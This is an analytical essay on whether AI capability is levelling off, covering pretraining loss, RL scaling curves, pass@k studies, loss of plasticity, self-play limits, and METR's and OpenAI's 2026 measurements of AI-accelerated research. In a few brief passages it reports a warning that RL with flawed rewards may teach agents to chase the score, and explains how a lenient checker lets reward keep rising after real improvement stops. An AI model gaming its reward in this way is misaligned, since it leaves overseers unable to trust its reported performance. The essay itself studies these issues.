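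Arithmetic accuracy rose with size, from 2.4% to 31%. Accuracy on the sentence pairs stayed around 60% at every size. Accuracy on the MMLU questions, which have four possible answers, stayed between 19% and 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but the loss on those questions fell from 3.1 to 2.1.

If the models had to answer with a letter, much of their improvement could have come from learning to produce a letter, which requires no mathematics. A loss of 3.1 corresponds to a probability of about 4.5% for the correct answer, and a loss of 2.1 to about 12%. An even guess among A, B, C and D would give the correct answer 25%, a loss of 1.39. A fixed preference for one letter could also explain why accuracy stayed at the same low figure whatever the size of the model. Marín instead describes the models as growing more confident in wrong answers.

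Marín also took two OPT models and exchanged their attention patterns, which govern how much weight a model gives each earlier token. In one direction, accuracy on MMLU fell to zero. He accepts that patterns from a model of one size may not work in another. The sample also seems to have been tiny. Before the exchange, the two models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU, which is hard to reconcile with 20% in the main experiment and would be consistent with a test of 16 questions.

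The main result shows that loss can fall without accuracy rising, but it is weak evidence about the limits of language models. Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 on models that were already old, and he doesn't claim that the findings apply to other designs or to systems with extensive further training. Within each family, the larger models learned from the same text as the smaller ones, so the experiment tested size without more data. Later models of the same general type, trained on far more text, passed 86% on MMLU as a whole, so an ability that stays flat across a 240-fold increase in size can still appear beyond that range.

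Neither the flat stretch nor the fall in the loss curve from 2023 to 2025 directly measures a change in ability. A small fall in loss may come from learning a format or from learning mathematics, and the average loss doesn't distinguish the two.

### What an observer in 2025 could have inferred

An observer in 2025 had good evidence that larger pretraining runs had become a worse investment than RL. GPT-4.5 was expensive and only somewhat better than its predecessors, companies were not releasing their largest models, and OpenAI's engineers complained about data. The observer could reasonably expect most near-term progress to come from sources other than larger pretraining runs.

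It was not reasonable to conclude that AI as a whole had levelled off. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress on Epoch's capability index sped up in April 2024, in the middle of the supposed stall. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October.

An outsider also could not have shown that the scaling law had broken, because that required the loss and training compute of several models, and the companies published neither. Even someone with OpenAI's curve should have concluded in December 2025 that the company's pretraining had nearly stalled, for reasons that could not be determined from the curve. The stall lasted through several releases, but it did not meet the conditions for a plateau because pretraining compute had not grown steadily from one model to the next. The stall was not evidence of a missing ingredient, but there was also no assurance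 that pretraining would recover, since a shortage of good data might have lasted.

How far the recovery supports the sufficiency thesis depends on its cause. If most of the fall in 2026 came from larger runs, then more of the same inputs was enough. If it came from new training methods, critics can say that the old ones had stopped producing gains, and the recovery supports only the looser version of the thesis, which allows for better algorithms. OpenAI credits both research and compute but doesn't say how much each contributed. Knowing the training compute of its 13 models would do much to answer the question.

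## Does learning from experience level off?

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved between 2023 and 2025, but its models still became much more capable. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published a comparison of pretraining loss and capability on 4 December 2026. He measured capability with AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to the Chinese news site IT之家. OpenAI's models gained more capability than these with little change in loss.

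| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher, well behind o1 and o3. Kaplan attributes the gains at equal loss to large-scale reinforcement learning. He was arguing against a proposed industry limit on pretraining loss, which would have restricted GPT-4.5 before o3, which was more capable.

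Part of the gain comes from o1 and o3 writing out far more reasoning steps than GPT-4o before they answer. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model to work at three levels of effort and tested it on the 2026 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Its score rose from 68.8% with answers averaging about 2,400 tokens to 90.8% with 8,100, but only to 91.4% with 20,800. RL still helps explain the gain from longer reasoning, because the companies used RL to teach their models to make good use of the extra steps.

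Epoch AI notes that the 2024 speed-up in its index roughly coincided with the companies' turn to reasoning models and RL. The match is loose, because the speed-up came five months before OpenAI released o1. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that the speed-up may also be smaller on tasks whose results are hard to check. Kaplan's figures are still good evidence that experience can add ability when pretraining adds almost none, but they don't show how long it can keep doing so.

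### The S-shaped curve

The best evidence on that question comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) training models on mathematics problems with automatic checks. Every hundred training steps, they measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

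R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. A higher B or a lower C_mid makes training more efficient without changing A.

Their longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. From the first 50,000 they estimated a ceiling of 64.5% and a B of 1.70, and the second half of the run closely followed the prediction. To see what such a curve implies, suppose that the model started at 24.5% and reached its midpoint after 5,000 GPU-hours. (These two values are assumptions for the example.)

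| GPU-hours | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 44.5% |
| 10,000 | 55.1% |
| 20,000 | 61.0% |
| 40,000 | 63.4% |
| 80,000 | 64.1% |

The first doubling of compute adds more than ten points for 5,000 GPU-hours, while the last adds less than one point for 40,000. Near the top of the curve, each doubling closes about 69% of the remaining distance to the ceiling. Under the pretraining law with an exponent of 0.05, a doubling removes only 3.4% of the reducible loss. Unlike pretraining, an RL run of this kind therefore makes most of its possible gains fairly quickly and then plateaus.

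The ceiling applies to one model, one set of training problems and one training method, and some technical choices changed it a lot, most strikingly numerical precision. In large RL runs, one program generates the answers and another updates the model, and small rounding differences make them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so these errors disturb learning. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer at higher precision, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Rounding was therefore much of the reason the earlier run flattened at 52%, though someone watching that run might have suspected a missing ingredient.

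Replacing one popular loss function with either of two newer ones also raised the ceiling considerably. So did larger batches and longer answers, though both slowed early progress. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. Other choices mainly changed how efficiently a run used compute. For example, letting the chips that generate answers keep working while other chips update the model brings a run to much the same ceiling sooner. Once the researchers had combined the best choices, undoing any single one made little difference to the ceiling, so the gains from individual choices don't simply add together.

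The estimated ceiling also depends on the type of curve fitted. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of their longest run, it predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%. Leaving out more of the early data changed that prediction to 74%. The S-curve predicted 64.5% in both cases, which is a good reason to trust it for this run. But some runs show no sign of a ceiling.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a base model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line to scores from the first 200 steps, plotted against the logarithm of compute. Both fitted almost perfectly. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled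 off. A good fit to the early part of a run therefore doesn't show whether the run is about to plateau.

The level a model can reach through RL also depends on its pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on human chess games, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss almost always did better after the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more games improved faster during RL. A one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

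The chess experiments also suggest how to divide compute between pretraining and RL. For the smallest model in this comparison, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total compute budget grew. Starting RL too early wasted compute because the model was still too weak to learn much from the puzzles. If large models behave the same way, a better pretrained model could end a plateau in RL even if nobody improves the RL method.

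### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If RL only makes a model more reliable at things it can already do, the pretrained model limits what RL can achieve. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a success rate of only 1% per attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

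Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise a model's average score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After RL, it solves six of them 90% of the time and the other four never. Its average score on one attempt rises from 5% to 54%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve all ten, while the trained model can solve only six.

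In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models did better than their base models on one attempt at mathematics, programming and visual problems, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the score on one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

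Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions on a school mathematics test and found that the base model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of 25. The base model also assigned high probabilities to the RL-trained model's answers, which suggests that it could have written them. Distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. The researchers left open whether much more RL could do the same.

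*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) had already reported that an RL-trained model kept a lead of 13 to 30 points over its base model at up to 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues got the opposite result with models from the same project, so the outcome must depend on the model, the test or the way of prompting. Later in 2025, the ProRL team did a longer training run. According to Khatri and colleagues, the team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on varied reasoning tasks for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model.

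The 2026 experiments explain much of the contradiction. Cheng and colleagues compared the share of problems that models solved within 1,024 attempts. RL usually reduced this share in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised it from 34% to 51%, and raised the score on one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%. Adding coding problems to the training data reversed the effect on a programming test. RL can therefore increase or reduce the range of problems a model can solve, and large gains tend to appear on tasks where the base model scores low.

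They also looked at how the models solved 240 questions, sampling 16 answers to each question from each model. RL reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that none of the base model's answers had used. On one coding question, all 16 base answers compared every possible pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster binary search. This doesn't prove that RL invented the strategy, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time will be absent from 16 samples 44% of the time.

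In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that the base model already has most of the skill. They had a small base model answer 120 AIME problems, and substituted the RL-trained version's token wherever the two models' top-ranked next tokens differed. Changing only about 4% of positions this way recovered 90.5% of the improvement from RL. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later tokens.

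The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. So RL had taught the model a small number of important decisions but made its answers somewhat less varied. The 4% figure is easy to overinterpret, though, because each inserted token changes everything that follows, and the combined answers were almost twice as long as the base model's. RL was also still needed to learn which decisions to make.

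Shen and colleagues studied chess, where they could track the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Tang and colleagues suggest that over a long training run, RL first widens the range of problems a model can solve (discovery) and then makes the model more reliable within that range (sharpening).

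*Primitives and Paths* (2026) cautions against treating success over very many attempts as a perfect measure of what a base model can do. More basically, reliability and ability are hard to separate. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about once in 70,000 attempts, so even 1,024 attempts give it only a 1.5% chance of succeeding at least once. If RL raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time. RL has only made existing skills more reliable, but for any practical purpose the model can now do something it couldn't do before.

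This weakens Yue's result as an argument for a low ceiling, because most of the tests involve short problems. A limit remains where the model almost never takes a necessary step. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and RL samples 16 answers, the chance of at least one success is 0.16%. Without a success, optimisation stagnates, as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) puts it. The model therefore learns least from the problems that most need new reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point and proposes a curriculum to overcome the limit. Training first on easier problems, if someone can find suitable ones, can make the necessary steps more common before the model attempts the hard problems.

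### The cost of further gains

RL could also become too expensive before it reaches a ceiling. Toby Ord made this argument in October 2025, using charts that OpenAI had published for o1 and o3. Raising a score on AIME problems from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times as much compute when the model was answering, or about 10,000 times as much compute for RL training. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in answering compute.

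One reason is that RL provides little information per unit of compute. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, whereas in RL a model may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was correct. Ord estimated that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of compute.

RL was nonetheless cheap to scale up at first, because companies started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, o1's RL added 1% to the cost of pretraining. Using ten times as much RL for o3 would then have raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, an increase of only 9%. Once a company spends as much on RL as on pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and the other leading companies were close. An improvement as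 large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 might need a million times the RL compute, which no company could afford.

RL compute started from a small base. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. RL compute could therefore grow about 27-fold before it equaled pretraining compute. If it grew tenfold each generation, as it did from o1 to o3, it would reach that point in less than two generations.

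Ord is right that this period had to end, but his estimate of what comes next is less certain because it relies on a few charts of competition mathematics results and assumes that companies keep using similar methods on similar base models. Better training methods and larger models both changed the curves that Khatri and colleagues measured. Ord also assumed that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply a few months later. IT之家 reports that, according to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, so a year of rapid progress evidently didn't require a million times the compute.

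Even on Ord's figures, progress would slow down rather than plateau. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, which is a gain of 15 points for each tenfold increase. If RL compute could grow only fivefold a year, like training compute as a whole, the score would rise by about 10 points a year until it approached the maximum. The 60-point gain would take almost six years, which is much slower than the progress from o1 to o3.

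### Networks that stop learning

So far the network itself has been able to keep learning when given useful experience, but networks can lose that ability. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, trained an image-recognition network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to tell two kinds of object apart. The network reached about 89% accuracy on early tasks but only 77% by the 2,000th, roughly what a network with no hidden layers can do. The later tasks were no harder, so the drop occurred because long training had made the network worse at learning.

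A network that has lost plasticity can't learn a new skill properly, unlike one that suffers only from catastrophic forgetting. This happens partly because some units get stuck at zero whatever the input, some weights grow so large that ordinary updates hardly affect them, and many units come to duplicate one another. These changes reduce how many of its parameters the network can use, even though the total stays the same.

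Dohare and colleagues proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation. Like ordinary training, it adjusts the weights after each error, but it also measures how much each unit contributes to the output and occasionally replaces one of the least useful with a new random unit. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does, and the algorithm doesn't replace it until it has had time to become useful. With this change, the network kept learning through thousands of tasks. The method also helped a simulated walking robot adapt as the friction of the ground kept changing. Oak Lab's plan to keep adding random units follows the same idea.

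Later work made the problem look more manageable. In 2024, Lyle and colleagues found that loss of plasticity has several independent causes and that treating only one often fails. They got good results by combining layer normalisation, which keeps signals inside the network on a steady scale, with weight decay, which shrinks large weights. Developers of language models already use techniques of this kind, so their models may have some protection.

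Long RL runs on language models have mostly failed for other reasons. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, training collapsed without a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. The model's answers lost their variety, so it stopped exploring, and then its reward crashed. Rounding differences like those Khatri's team found could cause a collapse within about 800 steps, and correcting them kept training stable.

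Tang's team also restarted the model partway through. They took the best answers from the first stage of RL, trained the original base model on shortened versions of them, and resumed RL. On the 2026 AIME, the score rose from 84.2% after the first stage to 88.1% after the restart and 92.5% after more RL. This shows a practical way for developers to get around lost plasticity, by transferring what the old network has learned to a fresh one. But the team restarted the model to shorten its answers and remove accumulated numerical errors, so the result isn't evidence that the first network had lost plasticity.

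Restarting is less attractive for the agents that Silver and Sutton want, which would learn continuously for years. Khatri and colleagues kept their longest run stable for 7,400 steps, but on one kind of task. Nobody has shown that a large language model can keep learning new kinds of tasks for years without losing plasticity. This is one reason to expect trouble with continual learning even if RL before release keeps working well.

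### When a game has nothing left to teach

Self-play avoids the problem of tasks that are too hard to produce any reward. AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was. Even when AlphaZero was very weak, one side usually won, and it could learn from the result. As it improved, its opponent did too, so the games gradually became harder.

Learning from experience can level off because there is nothing left to learn. A program that learns noughts and crosses by self-play soon draws every game, because neither side can force a win. It would learn nothing from another billion games. Checkers has far more possible positions, but in 2007 Schaeffer and colleagues proved that it too is a draw if both sides play perfectly. A perfect checkers program would not improve with better hardware, and this plateau would not be due to a fault in its learning algorithm.

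Chess remains unsolved, but learning slows when strong, closely matched programs draw most of their games, because each game then gives little information about which moves were better. In a 1,000-game match against the leading program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

A program can also stop improving while it still has much to learn about a game. KataGo, a Go program trained mainly by self-play, plays far better than any human. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97% of games by leading it into positions it badly misjudged. KataGo had probably met few such positions because it trained against versions of itself that played in similar ways. In self-play, the opponent is part of the environment, so a program can run out of useful experience well before it masters the game.

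A model learns only from the tasks that its developers provide, even though the open world is much larger than any board game and there are always more theorems to prove. Khatri and colleagues trained a model on problems from a set of about 53,000 and added compute by going through the same ones again. They found it helpful to drop any problem once the model had solved it at least 90% of the time. With a fixed set, this policy eventually leaves only problems that the model can't solve.

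### Finding the cause of a ceiling

When an RL curve flattens, the cause may be the learner, its environment or the reward. The curve looks much the same in each case, but researchers can distinguish the causes by changing one of the three and continuing to train.

| Suspected limit | Change to make | Result that would support the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks | Give the same model new or harder ones | It improves again |
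| The model or training method | Put a better learner on the same tasks | It reaches a higher score |
| Lost plasticity | Train a fresh copy on the same experience | The copy overtakes the old network |
| The reward | Check the answers by an independent method | The reward and the independent score diverge |

Tang and colleagues came close to testing whether the tasks were the limit. After 2,800 steps they switched their trillion-parameter model to harder problems, and it kept improving. But its reward was still rising before the switch, so they hadn't shown that the first set was exhausted. They also trained a 104-billion-parameter model the same way. After the first stage of RL, it scored 65.3% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 84.2% for the larger model, so the learner was clearly part of the limit.

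A faulty reward can create a false plateau or hide a real one. If an automatic checker rejects one correct answer in twenty, a perfect model will appear to plateau at 95%. If the checker accepts wrong answers that look convincing, the reward can keep rising after the model has stopped improving. According to IT之家, Kaplan warns that relying heavily on RL with flawed rewards may teach agents to chase the score. The risk grows as problems get harder. When Tang and colleagues moved to more difficult problems, simple answer matching became unreliable, and they had to use another language model as the judge.

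Researchers can also miss a stall if the test set resembles the training problems. In some small-batch runs by Khatri and colleagues, scores kept rising on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems but stagnated early on other benchmarks. The model was still learning its environment, but less of what it learned was useful elsewhere. Larger batches avoided this, so the cause was the training method rather than the supply of problems.

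More than one limit can apply at once. The 64.5% ceiling was partly due to the model, because a larger one scored higher on the same problems. Different problems might also have raised the smaller model's ceiling, but that wasn't tested in the same run. Until somebody varies both the model and the problems, an RL plateau is evidence about a particular combination of model, method and tasks, and only weak evidence about learning from experience in general.

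## Is capability still rising, and on which tasks?

Single training runs level off, but the broad measures of AI capability were still rising as of December 2026, some faster than before. Most of these measures use tasks whose results a program can check, so they are weaker evidence about work that depends on judgement.

### The trend since 2024

Growth in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) showed no sign of slowing through June 2026. Epoch AI finds that this growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, and the score kept rising at about the faster pace. OpenAI's o1 scored 142 in December 2024, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and the record was 162.5 by June 2026. The best score rose by about 13 points a year between o1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and by about 15 a year after that.

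Time horizons rose too, but they became harder to measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take a person 4 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take 12 hours. The previous leader, released two months earlier, could complete tasks half that long. But Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability, and METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. At the bottom of that range, Opus 4.6 would be no better than its predecessor.

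### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public scores leave out the models that companies keep for their own use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how fast the company's models were improving. The team held about 15 interviews and examined data on unreleased models, training compute, headcount and Anthropic's use of AI. It published its findings on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

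METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. On AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's public index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies that the old one was about 15, close to the pace of Epoch's index.

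METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute was still growing, so this doesn't mean that compute had stopped mattering. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. On that estimate, if the rate of progress has doubled, the other causes alone would have raised it to only about 1.2 times the old rate.

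On this account, the extra progress came mostly from improvements that researchers found with AI's help, not from faster growth in the inputs. That supports the looser version of the sufficiency thesis, which allows for better algorithms, more than the stricter version, in which today's methods are already enough.

The estimated size of the acceleration depends on the method and on which models are included. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of method, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that recent unreleased internal models raised it to 1.9. dprkay prefers to interpret the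 data as a one-time jump with Claude Mythos, Anthropic's largest class of model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. These disagreements matter a great deal for forecasting 2027 but much less for the question of a plateau, because even at 1.1 progress would not have slowed.

A harder problem is that outsiders can't check the work. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly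 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some internal disagreements. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

The redactions weaken the claim about causes more than the claim about speed. Anyone can see that Anthropic's public models have improved quickly, but readers must largely trust METR for the 80% figure. METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, though it says its view on this changed several times as it received more detailed data.

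### The year's mathematics

The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to dismiss as an artefact of benchmarks. The most famous is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpöge in November, every step of which has been checked by computer. AI also helped settle a problem that had been unsolved for 87 years, and OpenAI's models answered several other open questions. To illustrate the pace of progress, Rodriguez notes that in late 2025 it was impressive for Claude to build an office chat app by working alone for more than 30 hours.

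Nobody had solved these problems before, so developers could not have trained their models on the answers. Open problems also have no maximum score for models to reach and stay at, as old benchmarks do. So the ability to prove theorems was not on a plateau.

Mathematics is also close to the best case for current training methods, because proofs can be checked and mathematicians had stated these problems precisely long before AI solved them. AI could get better at solving such problems without getting better at deciding which problems are worth posing.

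### Work that a program can't grade

METR worried in 2025 that benchmarks might exaggerate how useful AI models were. Companies train their models with RL on tasks that a program can score, so METR thought the models might do better on such tasks than on others. A program can test whether code runs, for example, but it can't easily test whether the documentation is any good (METR, *Research Update*, 2025).

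The time-horizon tasks differ from a job in more than their automatic scoring. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences that METR had already acknowledged: the tasks involve no other agents to coordinate with, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few have a penalty for mistakes. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a small and unrepresentative sample, and concludes that the graph is nearly worthless as evidence about AI replacing office workers. He is right that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do 12 hours of somebody's job. But the tasks were just as artificial when the horizon was only four minutes, so their artificiality alone can't have caused the rise.

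In their update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tried to fill some of these gaps by adding tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that are more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse at tasks that call for judgement.

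Two of the new tests concern judgement that matters for AI research. In the first, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In the second, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The first result is striking but easy to overinterpret. If one in ten AI-designed evaluations were useful, a batch of 20 would still contain no useful ones 12% of the time. The result's significance also depends on how many human-designed evaluations the same researchers would reject, since most research ideas are not very good. And a score of zero can't show whether models are getting closer, because a design that fails for one fixable reason counts the same as a hopeless one.

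The philosophy test may be more worrying than the other test for supporters of the sufficiency thesis, because models only had to recognise good work, not produce it. Developers often use a model as the judge in RL where no proof checker exists. If models judge arguments badly, training them on those judgements would teach them to write arguments that a bad judge rates highly.

Both tests give a level at one date, so neither can show a plateau. An earlier METR study covers several generations of model, though on research with a clear numerical score. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR let six AI models continue from a recent record, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People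 spend about $2,500 for each further 1% gain in speed, most of it on ideas that fail.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. Their successors, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. Those gains were poor for the money spent, but they came within about a year of the earlier models' failure. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the AI ideas usable but many of them unoriginal. The contest also shows that a task with an exact score can still be difficult for AI if it requires thinking of something nobody has tried.

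### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses real work by the company's own staff, rather than artificial tasks, to estimate how often agents complete research tasks without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures for particular tasks with August to October figures for broader categories from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

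| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The order is almost the reverse of what we would expect if all that mattered were whether a program can check the result, which would put code near the top and communication near the bottom. Different standards of success may explain some of this, because a passable status update is enough but nearly correct serving code can bring down a system. Task length may also explain some of it. Still, the figures fit poorly with a neat division between checkable work that AI masters and uncheckable work that it can't do. But TechRadar reports that research judgement and experiment planning remain weak points, and work that looks finished can contain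 mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

Part of the rise since March could also come from a change in which tasks researchers delegate. For example, if every task were either monitoring a run, where agents succeed 79% of the time, or writing serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time, increasing monitoring from none of the tasks to 39% of them would raise overall success from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain some of the gain. Changes in delegation may instead hide some improvement, since people tend to give harder work to an assistant that has done well.

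OpenAI's researchers behave as though the agents are useful. In October, the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices, up 62% in a month. In separate questions about what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its staff. These trades were hypothetical, and it is easier to offer such a trade than to carry it out.

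### Naam's gap between benchmarks and real use

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons bear little relation to what AI can do at work. He converts ECI scores into METR time horizons and compares them with horizons he finds in internal data from OpenAI and Google, all at an 80% success rate. He makes the same comparison with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI improves itself very quickly.

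| Projection | Multiple of OpenAI's real horizon | Multiple of Google's real horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI conversion for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI conversion for the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The conversion in the last row gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing by Naam's ratios gives real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than projected, so the gap is widening.

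OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check if we assume that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task doubles in length, as in METR's curves. We place the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

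Naam's figure of 12 minutes is therefore about right, but his claim about growth holds only at the 80% success rate. At that rate the horizon at OpenAI barely changed, while at 50% it doubled about every five months, not much slower than the four months Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. Agents seem to have become able to do many longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. But the 80% estimates extrapolate far below two hours, so success rates on tasks of 10 or 20 minutes would be a much better test.

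One of the three objections Naam answers in an addendum is that ECI may be the wrong measure to convert. This has some merit, because the converted figure of 26.7 hours is well above 16 hours, the point past which METR considers its own measurements unreliable. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he uses. That could explain much of the difference between the first and last rows of his table, but not the first row, where he compares each company's models only with that company's other models.

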